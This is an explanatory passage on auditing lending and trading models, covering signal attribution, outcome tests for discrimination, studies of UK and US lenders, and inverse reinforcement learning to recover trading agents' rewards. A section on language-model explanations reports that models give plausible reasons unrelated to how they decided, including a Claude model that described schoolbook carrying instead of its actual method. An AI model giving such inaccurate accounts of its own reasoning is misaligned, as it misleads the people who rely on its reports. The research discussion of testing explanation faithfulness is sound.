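A trading firm can divide a position among the signals behind it in the same way. Suppose a fund holds £4 million of a share because its recent price trend adds £3.5 million, good earnings news adds £1 million and a high valuation subtracts £0.5 million. Adding up these breakdowns across 200 positions might show that price trends account for 70% of the fund's holdings. The risk manager then knows that positions in apparently unrelated companies could all lose money at once if trends reverse. If a signal that usually adds £50,000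 suddenly adds £2 million, its data feed may be faulty.

When a position is capped, the credit each signal receives depends on the order in which the signals are added. Suppose the trend signal would add £4.5 million to a position and the news signal £1.5 million, but the fund caps the position at £4 million. If the trend comes first, it is credited with the full £4 million and news with nothing. If news comes first, it is credited with £1.5 million and the trend with £2.5 million. The Shapley values average the two orders, giving £3.25 million for the trend and £0.75 million for news. Yet deleting the news signal would not change the position, because the trend alone reaches the cap. A risk manager who wants to know what happens if a signal fails should remove it and rerun the model.

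Attributing a trading model's position to its input signals doesn't show whether those signals predict anything. A signal that fitted random noise in a backtest gets the same attribution as a good one if it moves the position by the same amount. When a reinforcement learning agent splits a large order into smaller ones, the attribution for one of the smaller orders may show only that the time remaining mattered. Judging whether it was sensible to sell at that point requires a simulation of the whole order, because the answer depends on what the agent would do with the rest of the order.

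### Reasons written by language models

A language model can produce a fluent reason for any decision, but that reason may have little to do with how the model decided. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), which tests models on financial tables, cites earlier work that found models' reasons plausible but unreflective of their internal reasoning. AlMarri treats such reasons as unverified claims and compares them with SHAP values for the same credit predictions. This check is sensible, but SHAP has to feed the language model made-up records, so a mismatch could come from faults in SHAP.

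Language models are not reliable at explaining other models. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, language models ranked the inputs to a credit model by importance, and their rankings generally agreed poorly with those from SHAP and the regression. A bank can avoid this problem by calculating each input's contribution separately and using the language model only to put the results into words.

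People's ratings of a model's explanation don't show whether it is faithful to how the model made its decision. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned to make mortgage decisions. Professional underwriters and potential customers preferred its explanations to those of an untuned model, including for clarity and trust. But a false reason could earn the same ratings if it were clear and sounded relevant.

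A better test changes the input that was listed as the reason for the model's decision. Suppose a model rejects 40 applicants, and the reason listed is unstable income. The tester gives all 40 a steady income, leaves everything else the same, and the model now approves 12. If rerunning the model on the unchanged applications would have approved 4 of them anyway, income seems to have decided only about 8 cases. The other rejections need a closer look, because some applicants may have had a second problem that was enough on its own for a rejection.

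The earlier trading tests give mixed evidence on whether models' stated reasons are accurate. Some predictions held despite large changes to the inputs, which casts doubt on any reasons based on those inputs. But hiding the share codes stopped one model from trading, which confirmed that its "blue-chip" reasoning had drawn on knowledge that was not in the data.

Researchers can also look inside a model. Probing trains a simple classifier on the network's internal numbers to see whether they contain a fact such as the applicant's sex. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so researchers also alter those numbers and check whether the decision changes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used related methods to trace how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. The model computed a rough total and the exact last digit along separate paths, but when the researchers asked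 for its method, it generated a description of carrying the one, as taught in school.

Little of this work seems to deal with credit or trading decisions, so its main contribution so far is clear evidence that a model's explanation of its own method can be wrong. A bank that rents a model from a vendor usually can't see the model's internal numbers, so it has to test the model by changing the inputs.

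### Why the inputs don't reveal the objective

An attribution depends only on how a system's output changes with its inputs. If two systems give the same output for every possible record, their attributions are the same, even if their developers built them for different purposes. The lender described earlier, which offers identical terms on every loan, approves the same people whether it ranks them by PD or by expected profit, so the attributions for those approvals are the same.

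Explaining a lender's final approval decision can reveal more about its objectives than explaining only its estimated probability of default (PD). An explanation of the PD would show that missed payments raised the estimate, which is true whether the lender then avoids late payers or seeks them out for their fees. An explanation of the approval could show that a higher interest rate or a history of late fees counted in an applicant's favour. Even then, a preference for higher rates might mean that the lender is pursuing profit or that it is trying to break even on riskier loans.

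Trading has the same ambiguity. If a market maker lowers both its bid and ask prices and the attribution points to the large number of shares it holds, the firm may be reducing its risk or trying to push the price down. Telling these apart requires looking at many decisions, especially those where the two goals call for different actions.

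## Inferring what a lending model optimises from its loans

Suppose a lender has £1,000 left to lend, and two applicants each want it for a year. Applicant A, from the earlier examples, has a PD of 2%, would pay 8% interest and has an expected profit of £66.40. Applicant B has a PD of 10% and would pay 30%. With the same 60% loss on default, the expected profit on B is 0.90 × £300 − 0.10 × £600, or £210. A lender minimising defaults would approve A, and one maximising profit would approve B.

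An observer learns less than this from most decisions, since a lender with £2,000 might approve both applicants. An auditor therefore has to look for pairs of applicants that the two goals rank differently. Suppose the auditor finds 1,000 pairs in which the lender approved one applicant and refused the other, and the two goals give different rankings for 300 of them. If the lender chose the more profitable applicant in 270 of those 300, it behaves as though it ranks people by profit, regardless of its written policy.

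A lender may also have a mixed goal, such as expected profit minus λ times expected loss, where λ is the weight the lender gives to losses beyond their effect on profit. The expected loss is £12 on A and £60 on B. A lender that prefers A must have λ above (210 − 66.40) / (60 − 12), or about 3. Choices between other pairs would narrow the range.

These comparisons need a PD for people the lender refused, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Economists have a test that needs repayment records only for the loans the lender made.

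### Marginal and average borrowers

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test in 1957 to detect discrimination. A lender that cares only about profit approves people until the next loan is not worth making, and it should stop at the same point for everyone. Its marginal borrowers, the ones it only just approved, should then be equally profitable in every group. If marginal female borrowers are more profitable than marginal male borrowers, the lender has been turning away women who would have been more profitable than some of the men it accepted.

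The same test can help identify a lender's objective. If a lender stops lending at the same PD for everyone, its marginal borrowers will default equally often across groups but may differ in profit. An auditor can compare several outcomes for marginal borrowers in each group. The outcome that is equal across groups is the one the lender appears to be optimising.

Comparing the average borrower in each group gives misleading results, as these made-up approvals in three towns show.

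| Town | PDs of approved borrowers | Average PD | Highest PD approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 1%, 3%, 11% | 5% | 11% |
| Burton | 7%, 9%, 11% | 9% | 11% |
| Corley | 4%, 5%, 6% | 5% | 6% |

The lender applies the same cutoff in Burton and Ashby, but borrowers in Burton default almost twice as often, which can make the lender seem to favour Burton. Ashby and Corley have the same average default rate, even though the lender refuses people in Corley whom it would accept in Ashby. Economists call this mismatch between average default rates and cutoffs the problem of inframarginality, because the averages depend mostly on borrowers who were never close to the cutoff.

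Loan records rarely show who was close to the cutoff when people make the decisions. The solution is to find a lender that assigns applicants to its staff at random. Suppose a strict examiner and a lenient one each see 1,000 applicants. The strict examiner lends to 600 of them, who bring in £150,000 of profit, and the lenient one lends to 700, who bring in £170,000. The applicants were alike on average, so the extra £20,000 came from the 100 extra loans, and a marginal loan earns £200. In general,

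marginal profit = (lenient examiner's profit per applicant − strict examiner's) / (lenient examiner's lending rate − strict examiner's)

Refused applicants count as zero profit, so the auditor doesn't have to guess how they would have repaid. But the examiners must affect profit only by deciding who gets a loan, and the lenient examiner must accept everyone the strict one would. The second condition fails if, for example, the strict examiner favours shopkeepers and the lenient one distrusts them.

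### Examiners judged on early defaults

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to a high-cost UK lender. The lender's loans to first-time borrowers averaged just under £300, lasted about five months and carried interest of roughly 600% a year. The data cover 45,507 first-time applicants, whom the lender's branches assigned to 254 examiners by blind rotation between 2012 and 2014. Examiners could accept or refuse an applicant but could not change the loan amount or interest rate.

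The examiners' goal differed from the firm's. Their bonus rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. The firm earned most of its profit later, when customers in good standing topped up their loans over the next year or two. Repayment of the first loan accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit. Paying examiners for long-run profit would have been difficult because 62% of them left within six months.

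Dobbie and colleagues measured long-run profit as everything a customer paid minus everything the lender paid out, including on later loans. They then estimated the difference in profit between marginal borrowers in different groups.

| Marginal borrowers | Difference in long-run profit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrant compared with native-born | £570 | £173 |
| Older compared with younger | £348 | £163 |
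| Female compared with male | −£10 | £128 |

The lender earned £197 from each marginal native-born borrower and almost four times as much from each marginal immigrant. A comparison that did not isolate marginal borrowers showed much smaller gaps. The result for women is less reassuring than it looks, because the standard error allows for a gap of about £250 in either direction.

The gaps show that the examiners were not maximising the firm's long-run profit, but they don't show what the examiners were doing instead. The evidence does not point to prejudice, which would have made examiners demand more of immigrants on every measure. Marginal immigrants would then also have had fewer early defaults, but Dobbie and colleagues found no sign of this for either immigrants or older applicants. The lender also sent foreign-born applicants to examiners with the same ethnic background, which makes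 hostility from native-born staff an unlikely cause.

The researchers propose that the bonus itself produced the gaps. In their model, an applicant's early results are a multiple β of long-run profit, plus noise, and β can differ between groups. An examiner with a bonus rate b and a personal cost t of approving a loan will accept an applicant if

b × β × expected long-run profit ≥ t

so the long-run profit needed for approval is t / (b × β). If t / b is £100, and β is 0.5 for native-born applicants and 0.25 for immigrants, the examiner requires £200 from a native-born applicant and £400 from an immigrant. This can happen without any dislike of immigrants. They only have to be more likely to miss an early payment, perhaps because their income is irregular, while still being good customers over two years.

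Further evidence fits this explanation. Among applicants with the same expected long-run profit, immigrants and older people were more likely to default early, while men and women did not differ. The researchers also used machine learning to rank applicants by early default and by long-run profit. The examiners' decisions closely matched a rule that minimises early default, but not one that maximises profit. This comparison matters because the lack of a gap in early defaults could, on its own, be due to imprecise estimates.

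The profit measure leaves out the cost of serving each customer. That cost could differ between groups, though a difference of £570 seems implausible on loans of this size. Some of the estimates also lose statistical significance under other specifications. The evidence that the bonus had an effect is strong for this lender, but it comes from one firm with unusual products.

According to the researchers, letting a model trained on long-run profit make the marginal decisions would have earned the lender about 61% more per applicant on those decisions, or 21% more across all applicants. It would also have removed the gaps between groups. But much of that profit comes from people who keep borrowing at around 600% interest, so the more profitable model would not necessarily have been better for customers.

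### A model trained on the same measure

A lender could replace its examiners with a model that predicts default in the first three months. The model's training label can have the same effect as an examiner's bonus. Suppose two applicants would each bring £300 of long-run profit. One has a steady wage and a 10% chance of an early default, and the other has irregular work and a 20% chance. With a cutoff of 15%, the lender accepts the first and refuses the second, even if both estimates are exactly right.

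The earlier tests of ranking, calibration and drift would not expose the problem, because they all use the label as the standard. The validator also has to test the approvals against the outcome the lender cares about, separately for groups whose income patterns differ.

Some of this is easier with a model than with examiners. An auditor can look up the label in the code instead of inferring it. The auditor can also find marginal borrowers directly by taking people whose scores were just good enough for approval. Alternatively, the lender can randomly assign applicants a cutoff, such as a PD of 10% or 14%. The two cutoffs then serve the same purpose as the strict and lenient examiners.

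The objective is harder to identify from the code if the developers trained the model to copy the examiners' past approvals. The code would show only that the model predicts approval, with no reference to early default, even though the old bonus influenced every training example. The outcome test would still detect the bonus's effect.

Lenders have a good reason to use early labels, since a model trained on two-year outcomes learns from out-of-date economic conditions. A reasonable compromise is to train on early defaults and check the long-run results of loans near the approval cutoff as they come in. The choice of label matters more for some products than others. Early default should track long-run profit much more closely on loans with no top-ups and few repeat customers.

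### Automated loans with unequal returns

When a lender sets an interest rate for each borrower, an auditor can apply the outcome test to those rates. A risk-neutral lender in a competitive market would set rates to earn the same expected return on every loan, so average returns should be equal across groups even if their risks differ. Comparing returns largely avoids the inframarginality problem.

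Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, used this version to audit 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US fintech platform made in 2019. Software made all the approval and pricing decisions. The researchers measured profit by the internal rate of return (IRR), the annual rate at which a group's repayments are worth exactly what the lender paid out:

amount lent = sum over periods of payment in period t / (1 + IRR)^t

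If a lender makes 100 one-year loans of £1,000 at 10% and four borrowers repay nothing, it collects £105,600 on the £100,000 it lent, an IRR of 5.6%.

| Borrowers | Annual return |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

Relative to their risk, women paid more than men, and Black borrowers paid less than other groups. The lender did not record race or sex, so Coots and colleagues used probabilities that the platform had estimated from names and addresses. Using these estimates may make the gaps look smaller than they are.

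A risk-averse lender could deliberately produce unequal returns by demanding a higher return on riskier loans. This platform did so, and it gave the researchers its target return for each loan. Its targets for men and Black borrowers were among the highest, and it lost a larger share of principal on their loans. The targets could explain the gaps in returns only if they were low for these groups, so allowing for risk aversion makes the gaps harder to explain.

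The researchers next looked for errors in the risk estimates. The platform withheld its risk score but provided all the inputs, so they used these to train a substitute model without race or sex. It underestimated default among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it among women, while its estimates for the other racial groups and for men were about right. The platform's score might have had different errors, so the researchers also compared borrowers charged the same interest rate. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. An outside auditor can repeat this comparison using only interest rates, defaults and estimates of each borrower's race and sex.

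Errors like these are enough to create unequal returns even when a lender wants the same return from everyone. In the example of 100 loans at 10%, suppose the lender expects 4% of borrowers to default in each of two groups. If 4% default in one group but 6% in the other, the lender earns 5.6% on the first group and 3.4% on the second.

Shopping around could also explain the gaps if men and Black borrowers were better at turning down bad offers. The researchers used 125,345 later applications to predict what returns would have been if everyone had accepted the first loan they were approved for. The gaps remained, although the prediction extrapolates from people who took loans to people who did not.

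The evidence therefore points to error rather than a hidden aim of charging women more. A lender with that aim would have set higher targets for women, and its risk estimates could have been accurate. This lender set higher targets for men, and a substitute model trained only to predict default made mistakes in the same direction as the gaps. The mistakes also cost the lender money on Black borrowers, which would not be expected if it aimed to exploit customers. The inference is strong but incomplete, because the researchers never saw the real score and conclude only that miscalibration explains at least part of the gaps.

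A lender that learned of such an error and kept it because it was profitable would in effect have adopted it as a goal. The simplest correction, adding race and sex to the substitute model, fixed its calibration, but US law forbids lenders to use either input. The researchers estimate that using such a model would raise women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points and lower that of Black applicants by 3 points.

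The test covers only the prices of loans that the lender made, so it misses some unfair treatment. A lender would pass if it refused half of its minority applicants at random and accurately priced the loans it made.

### Comparing a lender's scores with real outcomes

Coots and colleagues had every input to the platform's model, but they had to choose which groups to compare. An auditor who doesn't know which groups to choose can use the method in *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018), which is designed for outsiders who can't run the lender's model. It needs only past borrowers' characteristics, their scores and whether they repaid.

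The auditor trains two models on the same borrowers. The mimic model predicts the lender's score, and the outcome model predicts actual default. Both are additive models of the kind described earlier, with a separate curve for each input, so the auditor can subtract one curve from the other:

difference for input i = mimic model's curve − outcome model's curve

A positive difference means the lender's score assigns more risk to that input value than the defaults justify. The method also produces a confidence interval for each difference, which helps distinguish real differences from noise.

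Suppose a recent late payment adds 0.9 to the log-odds of default in the outcome model but only 0.3 in the mimic model. The lender's score then understates the risk of late payers. This may be because the lender wants their fees, or because the score is out of date. Tan and colleagues list other innocent explanations, including too few borrowers of one kind and a lender's model too simple to capture how two inputs interact. The method is therefore better at identifying what to investigate than at determining what the lender wants.

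Tan and colleagues tried it on loans made between 2007 and 2011 through Lending Club, an online peer-to-peer lender. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the US housing crisis, than for later ones, but the lender's ratings reflected this only weakly. They suggest that the company updated its model cautiously and with a delay, which would be a reliability problem rather than evidence of an unstated goal.

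The method can go wrong if the lender used an input that the auditor doesn't have. If that input also predicts default, both models tend to make their largest errors on the same borrowers, so the researchers tested whether the errors were correlated and found no significant correlation for Lending Club. They also tested the method on police risk scores whose construction was public. The mimic model correctly separated the eight inputs that one score used from eight that it did not.

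Two features of the method limit what it can reveal about objectives. First, the auditor may have to rescale the lender's scores to match observed default rates before training the mimic model. Rescaling removes any error that affects all borrowers alike, so the comparison would not detect that a lender had halved every PD. Second, the comparison misses any goal the lender applies only after scoring, such as ranking applicants by profit. To look for such a goal, the auditor can instead fit the mimic model to interest rates or approvals and check which inputs affect those decisions more than they affect default.

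### Willingness to pay and lifetime value

A lender that cares about profit has a reason to charge two equally risky people different rates. If a rate r leads a customer to accept with probability q(r), the expected profit on an offer of a £1,000 loan is

q(r) × [(1 − PD) × r − PD × loss given default] × £1,000

Two hypothetical borrowers both have applicant A's PD of 2%, and the lender breaks even on each at a rate of 1.2%. One compares lenders carefully, and their chance of accepting falls in a straight line from 100% at a rate of zero to nothing at 20%. The other seldom looks elsewhere, and their chance of accepting falls in a straight line to nothing at 40%. With straight-line demand, the most profitable rate is halfway between the break-even rate and the rate at which the customer always refuses. To maximise profit, the lender should therefore offer the careful shopper 10.6% and the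 other borrower 20.6%, even though they carry the same risk.

According to Smith, something like this happened on a Chinese peer-to-peer lending platform. She cites *Fintech and Gender Discrimination*, a 2023 paper by Chu, Sun, Zhang and Zhao, which found that using machine learning to inform interest rates led to higher rates for women. Women were less sensitive to price, so the platform could earn more by charging them more, even though the algorithm did not rate them as riskier.

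Other research on Chinese platforms is consistent with this account but doesn't establish it. *Gender Discrimination In Online Peer-To-Peer Credit Lending* (2017) found that women on one large platform were more likely than men to get funding, paid higher rates and defaulted less. The Asian Development Bank Institute describes a study in which loans to women had fewer defaults and a higher expected profit than loans to men. Both studies compare averages, and an error in estimating women's risk could produce the same pattern, as it did on the US platform.

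Price discrimination of this kind would show up in the audit by Coots and colleagues as unequal returns. They regard that as a strength of their test, since US courts have rejected market forces as a justification for such gaps. But an auditor can't tell from unequal returns alone whether a lender misjudges women's risk or judges it correctly and charges them more anyway, so the auditor also has to check calibration.

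Customer lifetime value is an objective that extends beyond a single loan. One of Smith's interviewees said her firm uses predicted lifetime value to decide whom to approve and how long it is willing to wait for a customer to become profitable. Lifetime value resembles the long-run profit that Dobbie and colleagues recommended and could benefit people with irregular incomes in the same way, but it also includes late fees.

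Lifetime value also seems to depend on what the lender sells. Smith cites an International Finance Corporation report in which 63% of fintech firms that tailored their products to women found that women had a higher lifetime value than men, compared with 38% of firms that did not. This suggests that a low score for women can partly reflect the lender's own choices. It doesn't prove that tailoring raises value, because firms with more valuable female customers may be the ones that choose to tailor their products.

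### Holding risk fixed

To find out whether a model prices by willingness to pay, an auditor can compare customers who are equally risky but differ in price sensitivity. Riskier customers are usually less price-sensitive because they have fewer alternatives, so a simple comparison of rates would not separate the effect of risk from that of price sensitivity. With the lender's cooperation, the auditor could run the test as follows.

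1. For a small random sample of applicants, raise or lower the offered rate by one percentage point and record who accepts.
2. Use the results to find a characteristic that predicts price sensitivity, such as whether the applicant has requested quotes from other lenders.
3. Estimate each applicant's PD from actual repayments, not from the lender's score, and sort applicants for loans of the same size and length into narrow bands of PD.
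4. Within each band, compare the rates that the lender's usual model offers to applicants with and without the characteristic.
5. Check that both kinds of borrower in a band really do default equally often.

The results might look like this.

| PD band | Requested other quotes | Average rate offered | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| Low | No | 10.5% | 2.5% |
| High | Yes | 17.0% | 10.0% |
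| High | No | 19.5% | 10.0% |

The lender charges borrowers without other quotes 2.5 points more in both bands. For risk to justify that gap in the low band, with a 60% loss on default, about 6.0% of these borrowers would have to default, rather than 2.5%. With 500 borrowers of each kind, the difference would be about 17 defaults, which is large enough to detect in most cases.

The auditor should compare offers as well as loans, because price-sensitive customers who receive a bad offer go elsewhere and don't appear in the loan records. The higher rate may also push some borrowers into default, which would make the lender's pricing appear to reflect risk. The random offers help test for this because they show how similar borrowers repay at different rates. Costs could also explain part of the gap, if customers without other quotes mostly come through brokers who charge commission.

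The training data can hint at what a lending model optimises before anyone runs an experiment. Records of people who declined a loan offer don't help a model that only estimates default, so a developer who includes them is probably modelling acceptance. The next step is to check whether the acceptance predictions affect the interest rate.

With some US mortgages, researchers can come close to holding risk fixed without an experiment. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy or guarantee mortgages that meet their standards, set the price of credit risk from a grid based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers are in the same cell, the lender pays the same price for their credit risk, so any difference in their rates must have another cause, such as the lender's costs or its view of what each borrower will accept. Researchers used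 this feature in a study of 8.7 million loan applications (Poets&Quants, 2019). Personal loans have no equivalent, because the lender usually sets its own price for risk.

A similar comparison can test whether a lender ranks applicants by lifetime value. Suppose applicant C matches applicant A in PD, interest rate and amount, but the lender expects C to pay £40 in late fees and to take another loan worth £60 in profit. A lender that minimises defaults or maximises interest profit on the current loan has no reason to prefer either, while one that ranks by lifetime value prefers C. The auditor should then vary the late fees and the repeat borrowing separately, because a lender that wants loyal customers and one that wants late payers would both choose C.

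## Recovering a trading model's reward from its orders

A single order reveals little about a trading agent's goal. An agent that sells 500 shares may be taking a profit, cutting its risk or carrying out one step of a longer plan. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers an agent's reward from its actions, therefore needs long sequences of orders.

### From orders to a reward

The auditor describes each moment as a state, such as the order book, the agent's inventory and the time left, and treats each order as an action. The auditor also needs a model of how the market moves from one state to the next. The procedure is then:

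1. Propose a reward, such as profit minus a penalty for holding inventory.
2. Work out the policy it implies, meaning how an agent with that reward would act in each state.
3. Calculate how likely the agent's real orders would be under that policy.
4. Adjust the reward and repeat until the likelihood stops rising.

If the second step assumed that the agent always takes the best action, one slip would give the whole record a likelihood of zero. The maximum-entropy form avoids this by making the probability of an action rise with the exponential of its value:

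P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

The sum covers every action available in state s. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a there, including what follows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′), where V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a market maker holds some shares. It can sell them now at a loss of 1 penny a share, or wait and expect to gain 1 penny a share. If its reward is profit alone, selling is worth −1 and waiting is worth 1, and the formula gives a 12% chance that it sells. If its reward also deducts 3 pence a share for holding inventory, waiting is worth −2 and the chance of selling rises to 73%. If an auditor sees the market maker sell in seven of ten such moments, that record is about 9,000 times more likely under the second reward than under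 the first. The penalty that best fits the record is 2.85 pence a share.

That figure depends on how much randomness the formula assumes in the agent's choices. If the choices are twice as noisy as assumed, the formula should use Q/2, and the same ten decisions imply a penalty of about 3.7 pence.

### Tests with a known reward

Researchers can test inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) by training an agent on a known reward and trying to recover that reward. Roa-Vicens, Chtourou and colleagues (2019) did this in *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics*, using a simulated order book with one price on each side. An expert agent traded against three simple traders for five steps, or until its inventory went beyond five units.

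In one version the expert's reward was the number of orders it filled. In the other it was

1 − exp(−α × (orders filled − β × size of inventory))

where α and β depend on the agent's aversion to risk. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, filling three orders and ending with an inventory of four earns 0.63, while filling two and ending with none earns 0.86. An agent that only counts filled orders would prefer the first outcome.

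The researchers compared three ways of representing the reward. The simplest was a weighted sum of the state's features. A Gaussian process assumes that similar states have similar rewards, without fixing the shape of the relationship. A Bayesian neural network can also learn curved relationships, and it has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. Each method learned from between 512 and 16,384 demonstrations.

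All three methods recovered the simple count reward fairly well, but the weighted sum did much worse on the curved reward. The Bayesian network did best as the number of demonstrations grew, and it ran faster than the Gaussian process. Because several rewards can explain the same behaviour, the researchers scored the methods by how much true reward an agent would lose by following the recovered reward, rather than by how closely the two rewards matched.

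This was an easy test, since the expert acted optimally and the researchers could calculate the market's transition probabilities exactly. A second paper, *Adversarial recovery of agent rewards from latent spaces of the limit order book* (Roa-Vicens, Wang and colleagues, 2019), used a harder setting, with three agents trained in a market model built from trading in Tencent shares between January and March 2018. To recover a reward, the researchers trained one neural network to generate orders and another to distinguish them from the expert's, and derived the reward from the second network's outputs. They also tried imitation, which copies the expert's policy without estimating a reward. They tested both methods in the market model on data from April.

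| How the expert was trained | Expert's average return | Share earned using the recovered reward | Share earned by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | 5,047 | 48% | 31% |
| Deep Q-learning | 4,177 | 51% | 38% |
| Policy gradient | 1,483 | 85% | 69% |

Agents trained on the recovered rewards outperformed imitation each time, which suggests that the rewards captured something that still applied when the market changed. But the agents earned only about half the return of the two better experts. An auditor could not tell from these figures whether the recovered reward was wrong or the new agent had not learned to pursue it well.

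### Telling real traders apart

With real traders, nobody outside the firm knows the true reward. In *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, Yang, Qiao and colleagues had the more modest aim of using recovered rewards to identify trading strategies. They had a month of complete order records for E-mini S&P 500 futures, which are contracts on the US share index. Andrei Kirilenko, one of the researchers, had worked at the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and three others had been its contractors.

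They described the market by the trader's inventory and the balance between buy and sell orders at four depths in the order book. Each of these five measures could be low, neutral or high, which gives 3⁵, or 243, states. The actions were placing or cancelling an order in one of ten price ranges, or trading immediately at the market price.

One study took 80 two-hour samples from each of the ten accounts that traded most and estimated a reward for each sample. A classifier trained on 60 samples per account then predicted which of two accounts each remaining sample came from. It was right 60.4% of the time using rewards from a linear method, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and 96.5% of the time using rewards from a Gaussian-process method.

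The better method, from Qiao and Beling's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012), makes no assumption about the form of the reward. It also handles traders who vary their actions. Yang and colleagues show one state in which two actions each made up 30% of the record and five others made up 7% to 11% each. The linear method has to treat one action as the trader's choice in that state, while the Gaussian-process method assumes only that the trader valued the most frequent actions above the rest.

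The 96.5% probably overstates how well the method would work on new data. The two samples from each morning overlapped by an hour, as did the two from each afternoon, and the researchers split the samples randomly between training and test data. About three-quarters of the test samples would therefore have shared half their trading period with a training sample. This overlap affected both methods, so it does not by itself explain the gap between them. The Gaussian-process method also gave the classifier thousands of numbers per sample, while the linear method gave it 243.

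Picking one account out of many is harder than choosing between two. If errors were independent, a sample compared with nine other accounts in turn would be matched correctly all nine times in only about 73% of cases. A recovered reward can also distinguish accounts without being the true reward. A simple count of how often each account took each action might tell them apart too, but the paper does not test this.

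Yang and colleagues propose that regulators use recovered rewards to detect new strategies and simulate how they would interact in a stressed market, but they do not report any regulator doing so. Classifying trading agents is still a research topic, as the title of *Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents* (2025) indicates. A surveillance team could use a fingerprint to notice that an account has started trading differently even if the reward is wrong, but it would need the correct reward to accuse the account's owner of a particular aim.

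### One holding, two explanations

More data often cannot settle which reward is correct. The textbook rule mentioned earlier, which turns a forecast into a position, shows why:

share of capital = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance)

Suppose a model puts 50% of a fund in shares with a volatility of 20%, so the variance is 0.04. If it forecasts that the shares will return 5% more than cash, its risk aversion is 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.04), or 2.5. If it forecasts 10% more, its risk aversion is 5.

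| Expected excess return | Implied risk aversion | Holding if volatility rises to 40% | Holding if the auditor sets the forecast to 6% at 20% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 12.5% | 60% |
| 10% | 5 | 12.5% | 30% |

Watching the model through a turbulent period would not help the auditor distinguish the two versions, because both cut the holding to 12.5%. The auditor can distinguish them only by knowing or controlling the forecast.

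Suppose the fund promised its clients a risk aversion of 5, and the shares have an expected return of 5% and a volatility of 20%. The right holding is then 25%. A model that holds 50% may have a sound forecast but take more risk than the clients agreed to, which is a wrong objective. Or it may have the promised risk aversion but forecast double the true expected return, which makes it unreliable. The two faults produce the same trades but need different fixes. Even comparing the forecasts with the market's actual returns would be slow, because at this volatility it takes about 64 years of returns for a five-point difference in the annual average to reach two standard errors.

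### Rewards that cancel out

Other rewards are indistinguishable even if the auditor knows every forecast. A reward of zero is the extreme case. If every action earns nothing, every action is optimal, so zero fits any record. The maximum-entropy form rules it out for most agents, because an agent with no reward would choose at random, but that form cannot rule out the effects of reward shaping. Shaping adds a term based on a "potential" Φ, a number that the developer gives to each state:

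new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is −2 for each unit of inventory. An agent that buys three units loses 6 points and gets them back when it sells the units. If it has to end the day with no inventory, the additions cancel whatever orders it places. The agent receives points for reducing its inventory, but its best orders are the same as they would be without those points.

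Developers add a shaping term to the reward to give an agent quicker feedback. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) uses shaping to speed up the training of a market-making agent without changing the optimal policy. An auditor could not tell from such an agent's orders whether its developers had used shaping, although an agent that has not finished learning may still behave differently because of it. If the auditor read the code instead, they could mistake the extra term for a second goal.

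Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that observing the same agent under different market dynamics or discount rates narrows the set of possible rewards. The discount rate matters because a shaping term that cancels out at one rate may not cancel at another. Suppose one state has a potential of 10 and the rest have zero. With γ at 0.9, entering the state adds 9 points and leaving it a step later subtracts 10, which is worth 9 at the time of entry, so the two cancel. If the agent has the same reward but a γ of 0.5, the later loss is worth only 5 and the agent has a reason to visit the state.

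Changing the market can separate explanations in a similar way. A market maker may pay to get rid of shares because its reward penalises inventory. Or its reward may be profit alone, and it sells because the traders who sold it the shares usually know that the price is about to fall. In a market where those traders have no such knowledge, an agent rewarded only for profit should stop paying to sell.

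Observing an agent in a new market helps recover its reward only if the agent has adapted to that market. A network trained in the old market and then frozen may keep trading as it did there, whichever reward it had. Retraining it requires the firm's cooperation, and a firm willing to do that could show the auditor the reward directly. An outside observer can instead compare the agent's orders before and after a real change in the market, but has to assume that the firm did not also change the reward.

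### Does any stable objective fit?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) software returns a reward even for an agent that trades by tossing a coin. Before estimating a reward, an auditor can therefore use a revealed-preference test from economics to check whether any fixed objective could explain the agent's choices. An agent fails the test if its choices contradict each other, for example if it chose A when it could have had B, but later chose B when it could have had A for less.

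Suppose an agent spends £120 a day on two contracts, one that pays £1 if a share rises that day and one that pays £1 if it falls.

| Day | Price of "rise" | Price of "fall" | What the agent buys | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40p | 60p | 60 rise, 160 fall | £100 |
| Tuesday | 60p | 40p | 160 rise, 60 fall | £100 |

On Monday the agent could have bought Tuesday's contracts and kept £20, so it must value Monday's contracts more. Tuesday's purchase implies the opposite. If the chance of a rise was the same on both days, no fixed objective that favours more money over less can explain both choices. The usual measure of the contradiction's severity is the ratio of the two costs, here £100 / £120, or 83%. The choices make sense only if the agent was willing to waste about 17% of its budget. A small contradiction could be due to rounding or a little randomness.

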